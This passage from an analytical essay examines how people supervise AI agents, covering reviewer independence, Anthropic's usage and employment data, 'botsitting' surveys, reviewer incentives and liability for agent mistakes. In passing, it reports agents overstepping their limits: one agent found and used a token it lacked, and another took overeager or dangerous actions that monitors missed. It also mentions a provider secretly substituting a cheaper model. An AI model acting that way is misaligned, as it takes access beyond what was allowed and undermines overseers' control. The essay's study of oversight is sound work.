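| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% |

If all the checkers miss the same 10% of misjudgements, adding a second checker cuts misses from 20% to 11%. A third cuts them to just over 10%, and more checkers cannot take them below 10%. The second may still be worth its cost. If a database change has an expected loss of $1,000, a second check that catches another 9% of misjudgements prevents about $90 of loss, probably for a few cents of computing. But it would be a mistake to cut human review on the assumption that the second check prevents $160 of loss, as an independent check would.

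People and software can miss the same things too. In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Also requiring the average tester's approval would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A separate AI reviewer is usually better than asking an agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods across seven coding models. On one benchmark, a separate reviewer raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and the cost by 13% to 25%. Self-checking, in which the agent's first attempt to finish was rejected and it was told to keep working, raised the share solved by 2.1 to 6.0 points and the cost by 60% to 76%. On a second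 benchmark, the two methods produced similar gains, but the separate reviewer was again much cheaper.

The reviewer in that study was always a Qwen model. If a shared origin were the main problem, the reviewer should have helped the two Qwen coding models least. On the first benchmark they gained more than any of the other five models, but on the second they gained less than the others' average. Using a reviewer from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence, which fits Toloka's finding that models from different companies often make the same errors.

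Hiding information from the reviewer also has mixed effects. Anthropic's classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's explanations and tool output. But Zhang's reviewers did better on the first benchmark, and about the same on the second, when they could see the agent's full record. They had to find faults in finished work and could run their own tests, so the record may have shown them where to look.

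New evidence is more likely than another opinion to expose a shared blind spot. Running the command showed Caper's reviewer something that rereading could not. Sometimes the evidence is already in the record. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72% of the records contained evidence contradicting the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A separate reviewer looking only for such contradictions could have caught many of these errors, even if it were no more capable than the agents that made them.

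## How do people supervise agents at work?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its products and how its own employees work. Surveys and interviews cover a wider range of workplaces but depend on what people remember. None of these sources include misjudgements that nobody noticed, so they are better evidence of how much attention people give agents than of whether they use that attention well.

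### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned the approval prompts off in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

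Some new users probably wanted fewer prompts from the start and took a while to change the setting. The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People so keen on agents may have trusted them more all along. The figures therefore don't show that a typical user would become twice as permissive with practice.

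They also predate auto mode, so a user who turned off the prompts in January had no classifier to block dangerous commands instead.

Most turns were too short for anyone to do other work in the meantime, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes in October, so people had to decide when to check on a long task in only a small share of turns. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed.

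### Why people interrupt more when they approve less

Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next approval prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt it. Once they turn those prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent while it works. A shift from approving to watching would therefore raise both figures.

This shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose auto-approved sessions went from 20% to 40% of the total, and the interruption rate in each kind of session stayed the same. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, the gap between the two kinds would have to be very wide, with users interrupting 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or notice trouble sooner, as Anthropic suggests.

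The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings are fair, because the intervention rate rose by only four percentage points but nearly doubled.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns that ended without one. The most common were as follows.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
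|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
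| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Experienced users step in to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, assuming they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction and didn't get one. Watching also works only for mistakes that unfold slowly or that someone can undo. A command to delete a branch, for example, finishes before anyone can stop it.

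Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This roughly fits Horvitz's rule, if complex tasks leave the agent less certain of what the user wants. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, which also use up users' attention.

A clearer request could have prevented some of these stops, but others are useful. When an agent stops because it lacks a credential, the supervisor may be glad of the delay, since the PocketOS agent instead found a token by itself.

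Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own programmers intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that intervening less did no great harm, but better models could explain both changes, and the success rate depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks succeeded.

### How often is a person involved?

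Anthropic also sells direct access to its models, which other companies build into their own agents. It had Claude classify 998,481 actions by these agents. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. Actions that looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8%.

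The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement shown in the records. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always correct, but those that found involvement were sometimes wrong. However, a customer's staff may review results later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

Even if a person was involved in every irreversible action, those actions would make up only about 1% of the actions that involved a person. The rest could be undone. Involving a person in those was surely worthwhile in some cases, because undoing a bad change to a database can take a lot of work. Involvement may also mean only that a person was giving the agent instructions, rather than approving what it did.

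The risk of an irreversible action is higher over a whole task than for a single action. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would make the chance much lower for most tasks and higher for a few. The sample also gives extra weight to long tasks with many similar steps, such as repeated file edits. Nearly half of the actions were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse.

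People appeared to be less involved in complex work, with a role in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Possible reasons are that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and that experienced users take on more of the complex tasks.

Complex work is not necessarily risky, though. Writing a compiler is complex, but a mistake in it may do no harm until someone uses it. Sending an email is simple, but sending it to the wrong customer can do harm immediately. Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. In these two cases, people supervised the riskier work more closely. The scores are only good for rough comparisons, and many of the riskiest actions appeared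 to be security tests.

### Inside a company that runs on agents

Anthropic's employees have gone much further. By August, the agents they ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*).

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) ("Employment changes inside Anthropic"), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, explains that the researchers included the time of every subagent, meaning a helper that another agent starts. If five subagents work alongside the main agent for an hour, the session counts as six hours, but the employee has only one conversation to follow. The six-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean each employee watched six agents. The researchers also assumed a 40-hour week. If employees really worked 60 hours, the ratio would be four to one.

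The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, an increase that 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the study, dates to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". It includes writing instructions for groups of agents, having one agent review another and building displays of what the agents are doing. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%, and that one attempt to reduce the load used an agent to sort requests from other agents.

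An AI classifier produced these percentages from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. They describe what employees used Claude for, so 22% is not the share of working time employees spent supervising. A chat that sets up an automatic check might take ten minutes and save hours of reading later.

Few employees could read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and estimated that non-technical staff, reading 250 words a minute, would need about half the working week to read it all. Hochstein gives the figures by department.

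| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent five hours a week reading would get through about 1% of the output. That may be enough if good tests check the rest, as they did when Claude translated Bun. The 43 hours in finance could be a more serious problem, because spreadsheets seldom have such extensive automatic checks. These figures measure how much the agents write, and much of it may not need reading, but checking work takes longer than reading it.

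Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports no difference in how often people deleted the code within 90 days or reversed the change. This is some evidence that quality did not suffer, since people should have removed more of the agents' code if loose supervision were letting many obvious mistakes through.

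This comparison can't rule out mistakes that nobody found within 90 days. People also choose what to delegate and may keep the trickiest code for themselves. Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It makes the agents, it tripled in size in a year, and one employee told the researchers about an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

### Does it matter if an agent waits?

Wilmers and colleagues found that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. They concluded that human attention is the bottleneck on agents' output. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, comes from an employee's description of the job.

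The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because elapsed time includes nights and weekends. If a session stayed open all week and the agent worked every minute of a 40-hour week, it would still spend 76% of its time waiting. Most sessions probably don't stay open that long, and most agents don't work every minute, so some of the waiting must happen during working hours, though the 80% figure alone doesn't show how much.

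An idle agent also costs very little, because it uses almost no computing power while it waits, whereas an employer still pays an idle employee's salary. Waiting does delay the agent's results, and how much that matters depends on when somebody needs them. If an agent finishes a report at six in the evening and nobody needs it until the next afternoon, a night of waiting does no harm. But if it stops to ask which folder to use five minutes after everyone has left, the company loses a night's work.

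Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Keeping them busy can easily matter less than checking their work carefully. In the worked example, checking a customer email at first prevents $8 of expected loss a minute. If leaving another agent waiting costs 50 cents a minute, the person should keep reading the email. Someone who judges themselves by how busy their agents are would stop reading too soon.

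Agents could make it clearer which requests are urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help just as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. If 20 requests are waiting, each takes three minutes and only one is urgent, a person who answers them in random order will take almost half an hour on average to get to the urgent one. If the agents labelled it correctly, the person could deal with it first.

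Replacing the human supervisor with an agent does not keep the model busy either. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports on a night when one Claude Code session managed other agents as they built 11 features for a phone app. The manager approved each plan, and two AI reviewers checked the code. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included tests, builds, checks on a simulated phone, and time when an agent had stopped and was waiting for a message.

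After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Wilmers and colleagues count running tools as work, so the 26% isn't comparable with their figures. But the example shows that faster tests or better coordination can sometimes raise output without using more of anyone's attention.

### How much autonomy do other employers allow?

Other companies' systems tend to be more tightly controlled. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agents and studied 20 cases in depth. Of the 86 deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set the sequence of work in advance. One agent, for instance, always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Teams said they limited autonomy to keep their systems reliable.

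*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a survey in which about 74% of teams relied mainly on human evaluation to judge whether their agents worked. This doesn't show that a person read every result.

A ten-step limit can be reasonable or wasteful, depending on how often the agent makes mistakes. Under the square-root formula, with the same costs as in the earlier 16-step example, a person should check every ten steps if the agent gets about 1.4% of steps wrong, and every five if it gets about 6% wrong. An agent that gets 0.1% wrong could run for nearly 40 steps between checks. The survey dates from 2025, and today's agents make fewer mistakes on short tasks, so a limit that suited an older model may now take more attention than it saves. Some of the limits may also reflect short processes rather than distrust of the agent.

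Employers can also change people's jobs to fit the agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The companies reported few layoffs but said they were hiring less. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

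Reorganising could improve supervision if it gives checking to the people best able to do it, or weaken it if it gives checking to people who are already busy. The interviews show that companies reorganise, but not how often this improves or weakens supervision, and all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers.

### The time people spend on "botsitting"

Office workers say they spend a lot of time supervising AI. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) announced a survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do their jobs on computers. HR Dive reports that half were in the United States, a quarter in Britain and a quarter in Australia. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week. Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* reports that they also estimated spending 6.4 hours a week supervising it, or "botsitting".

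Glean sells workplace AI software, and in its announcement it blames the lost time on a lack of context. The company has an interest in presenting the problem as one that better tools can solve. The time estimates could still be about right, but people often struggle to say how long a task would have taken without AI.

It's also unclear whether the 11 hours saved each week already excludes the time workers spent botsitting. If it doesn't, the net saving is 4.6 hours. Three-quarters of respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better.

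Botsitting is broader than supervision in the sense used here, because it also includes tasks such as giving the AI context. British figures suggest that obvious corrections are only a small part of it. TechRadar's *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* reports that 77% of British workers had corrected or redone AI work in the past month and 26% in the past week. If everyone made corrections at the same steady rate, each worker would make roughly one every three weeks. At 6.3 hours of botsitting a week, that would be about 19 hours of botsitting per correction.

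The actual number of corrections is probably higher, since some people use AI much more than others and minor edits are easy to forget. Even so, people seem to spend most of their botsitting time preparing, prompting and checking. Better instructions or quicker checks might therefore save more time than an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

At $60 an hour, 6.4 hours a week costs $384 per worker. That is worth spending if it prevents more than $384 of mistakes, but the survey has no figures on prevented losses. HR Dive reports that people who spent at least 40% of their time botsitting were 73% more likely than others to be looking for a new job. They may dislike the work, or people in worse jobs may get more of it.

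### Do people give agents too much autonomy or too little?

Anthropic argues in its February study that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only one in a thousand turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

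As Anthropic says, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent ran. The tests also had no real consequences, and a 50% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, as Ord first suggested, an agent that succeeded at half of five-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Newer models can do much more, but the same gap remains between what they can often do and what they can do reliably enough to work unsupervised.

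People probably supervise agents too much on some tasks and too little on others. They supervise too much when they manually approve edits and tests that they could easily reverse. They supervise too little when they get tired of this and approve everything automatically, because they also stop checking the few actions they can't reverse.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample. Approving every action at five seconds each takes 83 minutes. Approving only the irreversible ones, at two minutes each, takes 16 minutes. This saves the person over an hour and gives each irreversible action 24 times as much attention. Someone still has to identify those actions correctly, and a few of the reversible ones may have serious enough consequences to need review too.

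The evidence for excessive caution is stronger than the evidence for excessive autonomy. Anthropic's data show a lot of human involvement in reversible actions, and many companies have limits that they set for older models. The evidence for excessive autonomy comes mainly from individual incidents and from experiments in which people approve dangerous actions. Neither shows how often ordinary users let agents do serious damage. The risk could still be large, since a few big losses can make up most of the total.

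Better data would separate tasks by type and count the losses as well as the time. An employer could have someone thoroughly review a random sample of the results that went through unchecked. Estimating a misjudgement rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500 results. For routine work, the employer could then have agents ask before acting on a random half of tasks and act without asking on the other half, and compare the total cost of attention, delay and mistakes.

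Such a trial could settle the question for code edits within months, but it would be far too slow for changes to a live database, where one disaster in 10,000 changes can decide the result. For database changes, the employer would do better to record the bad changes that reviewers stop and estimate what each would have cost.

Outsiders can't easily do this research. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data and that their publications often address questions the companies chose themselves. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies and analyse aggregate results. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they can oversee and intervene in what their agents do. Anthropic also plans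 to give independent evaluators access to internal data. To show whether people supervise agents well, the published figures would have to include the misjudgements that got through and their consequences.

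## Who has a reason to supervise carefully?

The break-even rule assumes that the person who checks an agent's work also pays for its mistakes. At work, these are usually different people. An employee who checks an agent's emails to customers puts in the effort, but the employer loses most of the $2,000 when a bad one goes out. Even an employee who never gets tired or complacent may therefore check less than the employer would like.

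### How a firm can lose when a worker chooses sensibly

Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task manually, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The model shows how the worker's choice can hurt the firm, because the worker weighs success against effort while the firm judges only the outcome.

The paper's illustrative numbers can be read as dollars. A success is worth $8 to the worker and $14 to the firm, while a failure costs the worker $6 and the firm $12. The gap between success and failure is therefore $14 for the worker and $26 for the firm. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the agent gets 65% right.

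Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker effort equivalent to $1.50, and that the firm bears 30% of this cost, for instance through higher pay for heavier work. Suppose also that the worker is so bad at checking that it isn't worth any effort. Delegating then has the following effects.

| | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Effort saved | +$1.50 | +$0.45 |
| Chance of success ten points lower | −$1.40 | −$2.60 |
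| Net effect | +$0.10 | −$2.15 |

The worker delegates knowing exactly how often the agent fails. This is the better choice for them because the effort they save is worth slightly more than their own share of the loss.

A slightly faster worker, whose effort is worth $1.30, would lose by delegating, so does every task by hand. This 20-cent difference in effort changes the firm's result by more than $2 a task.

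The abrupt switch from manual work to delegation, described earlier, can also hurt the firm. If the faster worker gradually became a better checker, they would keep working by hand until they could catch about 18% of the agent's errors with reasonable effort, and then suddenly delegate everything. The firm would then lose about $1.17 a task, because delegating at that detection rate is worthwhile for the worker but not for the firm. The firm would come out ahead only once the worker caught about 36%. Among workers who already delegate, checking effort rises gradually from zero as they get better at checking.

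A better agent can make the firm worse off too. If the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 67% and the faster worker were still poor at checking, they would start delegating without checks, and the firm would lose $1.69 a task.

The firm can respond by paying the worker more for each success. An extra reward of slightly more than $1 would persuade the $1.50 worker to do the task by hand. It would cost the firm about 75 cents a task and recover $2.15. But if the firm paid the same reward to someone who already worked by hand, it would spend 75 cents and change nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore find that a uniform bonus helps with some workers and loses money on others.

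They also fitted the model to one clinician from a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases and took 173 seconds per case. With an AI system's help, the clinician matched them in 39% of cases and took 117 seconds. The model describes this kind of behavior, giving up accuracy to save time, but the difference in accuracy comes from two cases out of 38. The fitted model also predicts that this clinician would rather work without the AI, so the example shows how to apply the model but does not confirm it.

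### Why paying for correct work gets expensive

An obvious remedy is a bonus for every correct result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that the bonus has to grow as agents improve. According to Wharton, their business school, they call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check of an email costs the reviewer $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the agent gets a share *p* of emails wrong, the check raises the chance of a correct email by 0.8*p*. The reviewer gains from checking only if

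bonus × 0.8*p* ≥ $2, which means bonus ≥ $2.50/*p*.

Meanwhile, the check becomes less valuable to the firm. If each bad email costs $2,000, the check prevents an average loss of 0.8*p* × $2,000.

| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct email | Loss the check prevents per email |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $160 |
| 1% | $250 | $16 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $1.60 |

The firm pays the bonus on nearly every email, because nearly every email is correct whether or not anyone checks it. A reviewer could collect almost all the bonus money by approving everything.

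The paradox matters only in a middle range of error rates. For the customer email in the worked example, a careful check is worth its $2 of effort when the error rate is above 0.125%, but the bonus needed to get one is worth paying only when the rate is above about 4%. Between those rates, the firm would benefit from a careful check but would lose money on the bonus. The example's error rate of 2% is in this range, since the check prevents $32 of loss and the bonus would be $125.

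The range depends on the stakes. For a database change that could lose $100,000, it runs from 0.0025% to about 0.56%. At the example's error rate of 1%, a $250 bonus is still worth paying because the check prevents $800 of loss. If the agent made half as many errors, the bonus would rise to $500, more than the $400 of loss the check would then prevent.

Most of the bonus is a gain to the reviewer, who earns $250 for $2 of effort at a 1% error rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

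### Ways around the paradox

A fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive without a payment for every correct email. At a 1% error rate, the fine would be $250. A careful reviewer would miss one bad email in every 500 emails reviewed and so pay an average of 50 cents per email, which the firm could add to their wages. At a 0.1% error rate, the average would still be 50 cents, but the fine would be $2,500, and few employees would accept those terms.

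The threat of dismissal works similarly for salaried staff. Suppose losing the job would cost a reviewer $20,000, and one missed error in ten leads to dismissal. At a 1% error rate, a check is worth $16 to the reviewer in job security, far more than the $2 of effort it takes. At 0.1%, it is worth only $1.60, which is less than the effort. The paradox therefore still arises with salaried reviewers, but at a lower error rate. Reviewers who fear dismissal may also reject every doubtful email, unless they are penalized for false alarms too.

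More elaborate bonuses have the same weakness. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They also prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment grows without limit as errors disappear.

Their proofs take the number of tasks as fixed, but an employer can reduce the cost by tying the bonus to a batch of tasks. At a 1% error rate, a $442 bonus for 100 emails without a single mistake makes it worthwhile to check them all. The bonus works because a careful reviewer has an 82% chance of earning it, compared with only 37% for one who approves everything. The average cost is $3.62 per email instead of about $250. But the firm has to find out about every mistake, and a reviewer who hears of one early has no reason to check the rest.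 At a 0.1% error rate, the batch would need to be about ten times as large to work as well.

Wharton lists three other ways firms may respond to the paradox: delaying adoption of better AI, leaving the AI unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains the last choice with a model in which more accurate algorithms can lead to worse combined results because the people working with them make less effort.

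In the email example, choosing a worse agent would be a mistake. With a 10% error rate and a $25 bonus, each email would cost the firm about $64.50 in bonuses and remaining errors, compared with $20 if it left the 1% agent unchecked.

Knowing where the agent is likely to fail is more useful. Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an agent made errors in 1% of its emails, and all of them fell in a recognisable tenth, the error rate in that tenth would be 10%. A $25 bonus on those emails alone would then be enough, and would cost an average of about $2.45 for each email the agent writes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people put in less effort when an AI prediction had high confidence, and that the best policy automated those cases and sent the uncertain ones to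 people.

### Paying reviewers to catch seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm place known mistakes, or seeded errors, among the real outputs and pay the reviewer for each one they correct. Unlike the agents' own errors, seeded errors don't become rarer as agents improve.

Suppose the firm seeds 5% of emails and pays $50 per catch. A check that catches 80% of errors then earns the reviewer

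0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2

on average, which just covers the effort. It is also the firm's average payment per email. The agent's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so $50 is enough whether the agent gets 10% of emails wrong or 0.1%.

Seeded errors also cost money to make. If each one costs $10 and 5% of emails are seeded, that adds 50 cents per email, and the scheme is worthwhile for a $2,000 email when the agent's error rate is above about 0.16%. The firm must also keep missed seeds from reaching customers. If reviewers missed a fifth of them, one email in 100 would go out with a planted mistake, which would do more harm than the scheme prevents if the agent is already good. Software that tracks which emails contain seeds can hold them back after the review.

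A firm that rewards reviewers for catching errors must also discourage them from flagging everything. A reviewer who flagged every email without reading it would earn 5% × $50 = $2.50 per email and be better off than one who checked. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying only for a correct answer, so the reviewer has to say what is wrong. If the reviewer can only approve or refuse, as with an approval prompt, the firm could deduct about $3 for each harmless action refused.

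Seeded errors are also a practical way to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. A reasonable estimate requires about 100 errors, which would take 10,000 outputs to collect at a 1% error rate but only 2,000 with errors seeded into 5% of outputs. People tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the catch rate measured with seeds may be higher than it would be without them.

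### Can reviewers learn to spot the seeds?

If reviewers recognise seeded errors at a glance, they can collect the rewards and ignore everything else. Even partial recognition makes the scheme more expensive. If a reviewer instantly recognises half of the seeds, the chance that any remaining email is seeded falls to about 2.6%, so the reward has to rise from $50 to about $98. The firm then pays an average of $4.39 per email, more than half of it for seeds that took no effort to find.

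Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the agent made and people later corrected. These look natural, but a firm with a good agent may not have many. A firm can make as many artificial errors as it wants, but has to keep them plausible. An error in a number, for example, has to be large enough that a careful reviewer would object to it but not so large that it is obvious.

The evidence that the scheme works comes from theory and simulation. In simulated labelling of a political survey, it achieved the same precision as other methods for about 80% less money. It still beat them when the simulated reviewers underestimated by 20% the chance that an ordinary item was seeded. No real reviewers took part, so the simulations can't show how quickly people would learn to recognise seeds over months of work.

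Reviewers may also learn to look only for the kinds of error that the firm knows how to plant. Most of the misses in *Looks Fine to Me* happened because people didn't think of what might be wrong. A reviewer trained on planted pricing errors may become excellent at checking prices and still miss a promise the company can't keep. Planting new kinds of error would help, but someone has to discover them first.

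Instead of planting errors, a firm could reward observable signs of checking, such as time spent or tests run. In Huang's model, this leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of abilities in which the firm loses from delegation. But observation can have side effects. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's feedback could lead to more work. When the evaluator could see how much the workers relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

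*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) finds that a lack of incentive to check is an important cause of overreliance on AI. But it reports that bonuses tailored to the situation can make people rely less on AI even when the AI is clearly better than they are. A reviewer who wants to look diligent may change correct work, so an employer should count unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors.

### Inspecting only some of the work

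In an inspection contract, the buyer examines the work closely only some of the time, and payment depends on what the inspection finds. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies such contracts between a user and an AI provider who might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The user first checks a cheap, imprecise signal, such as the length of an answer, and uses it to decide whether to pay for a full evaluation.

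An employer could treat reviewers similarly, by checking how long each review took and having a senior colleague examine the suspiciously quick ones. This saves the colleague's time, but reviewers who know the rule can leave an email open for a few minutes before approving it, so the employer would still need to inspect some reviews at random.

In theory, random inspection can cost almost nothing. Suppose an inspection costs $20 and reveals whether the reviewer did the $2 check. If the firm inspects 10% of emails, it has to pay the reviewer a $20 reward for each check it confirms, and inspections cost an average of $2 per email. If it inspects 0.1%, the reward rises to $2,000, but inspections cost an average of only two cents per email. The reward averages $2 per email either way, so the firm could keep reducing its total cost by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward.

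Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and examine two restrictions on it. In the first, the user can't commit in advance to how often they will inspect. The employer has this problem too, because skipping an inspection saves both the $20 and the possible reward, and reviewers will expect that. In the second, inspection can only reduce the payment, as when it reveals bugs in code, so the reward can no longer grow without limit.

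Inspection can also cost as much as it is worth. In one of their examples, $1 of effort produces $2 of value, but the buyer has to spend $1 to find out whether the provider made the effort. The effort and the inspection together cost $2, so the buyer gains nothing.

### When the losses fall on someone else

A firm that solves all these problems with its staff may still check too little if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a bad email costs $2,000 in total, but some of that falls on the customer, who acts on a wrong price or misses a deadline. The earlier formula for the best length of a check gives the following checking times for a firm that considers only its own share.

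| Share of the loss the firm bears | Checking time | Expected loss left, for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.4 minutes | $5 |
| 50% | 6.9 minutes | $10 |
| 25% | 3.5 minutes | $20 |
| 10% | 0 minutes | $40 |

At 25%, the shorter check saves the firm $3.18 per email and costs customers an extra $11.25. Customers who knew this might pay for better checking or go elsewhere, but they can rarely see how carefully a company reads its agent's emails.

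Liability makes the firm pay for harm to others. Under strict liability, it pays whenever its agent causes harm, so it has a reason to choose the full 10.4 minutes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court set the standard at 10.4 minutes, the firm would meet it, because that costs less than a shorter check plus full compensation. But a court can't easily tell whether a reviewer read carefully for ten minutes or just had an email open on the screen, so a negligence rule may encourage firms to keep good records more than to check carefully.

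Both rules are weaker in practice. If half of the customers who suffer a loss never claim, a strictly liable firm expects to pay for half of the harm and checks for 6.9 minutes. A small firm also can't pay more than it has. If a bad database change would cost customers $100,000 but the firm has only $20,000, it has a reason to check for 18 minutes instead of 26.5, and the expected remaining loss rises from $5 to $25.

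Calabresi argued that the law should place losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. With AI agents, that isn't always the firm that uses them. In the branch case, the agent's maker could reduce the risk for every user by changing a default setting, but only the user knew which branches they meant. A rule that put all losses on one would give the other too little reason to be careful.

Insurance protects a small firm from a ruinous loss, but it also gives the firm less reason to check. If a policy paid everything above the first $10,000 of a $100,000 database loss, the firm would check for about 15 minutes and leave $50 of expected loss, most of which the insurer would pay. The insurer can counter this by charging less to firms that take precautions. It can easily confirm a tested backup or a spending cap, but not careful reading, unless the firm can show how many seeded errors its reviewers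 catch.

Liability could also affect whether firms keep people who can do the work without AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how this skill fades and how people regain it by dealing with the AI's failures. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they have to handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay in practice. In the model, radiologists would have to handle more than nine in ten. That would use up most of the time the AI saves, so few firms would do it voluntarily. A hospital could instead keep a smaller group of radiologists in practice.

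### Legal duties to supervise

The law can also require supervision directly, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that edits code or answers routine emails would not normally count as high-risk.

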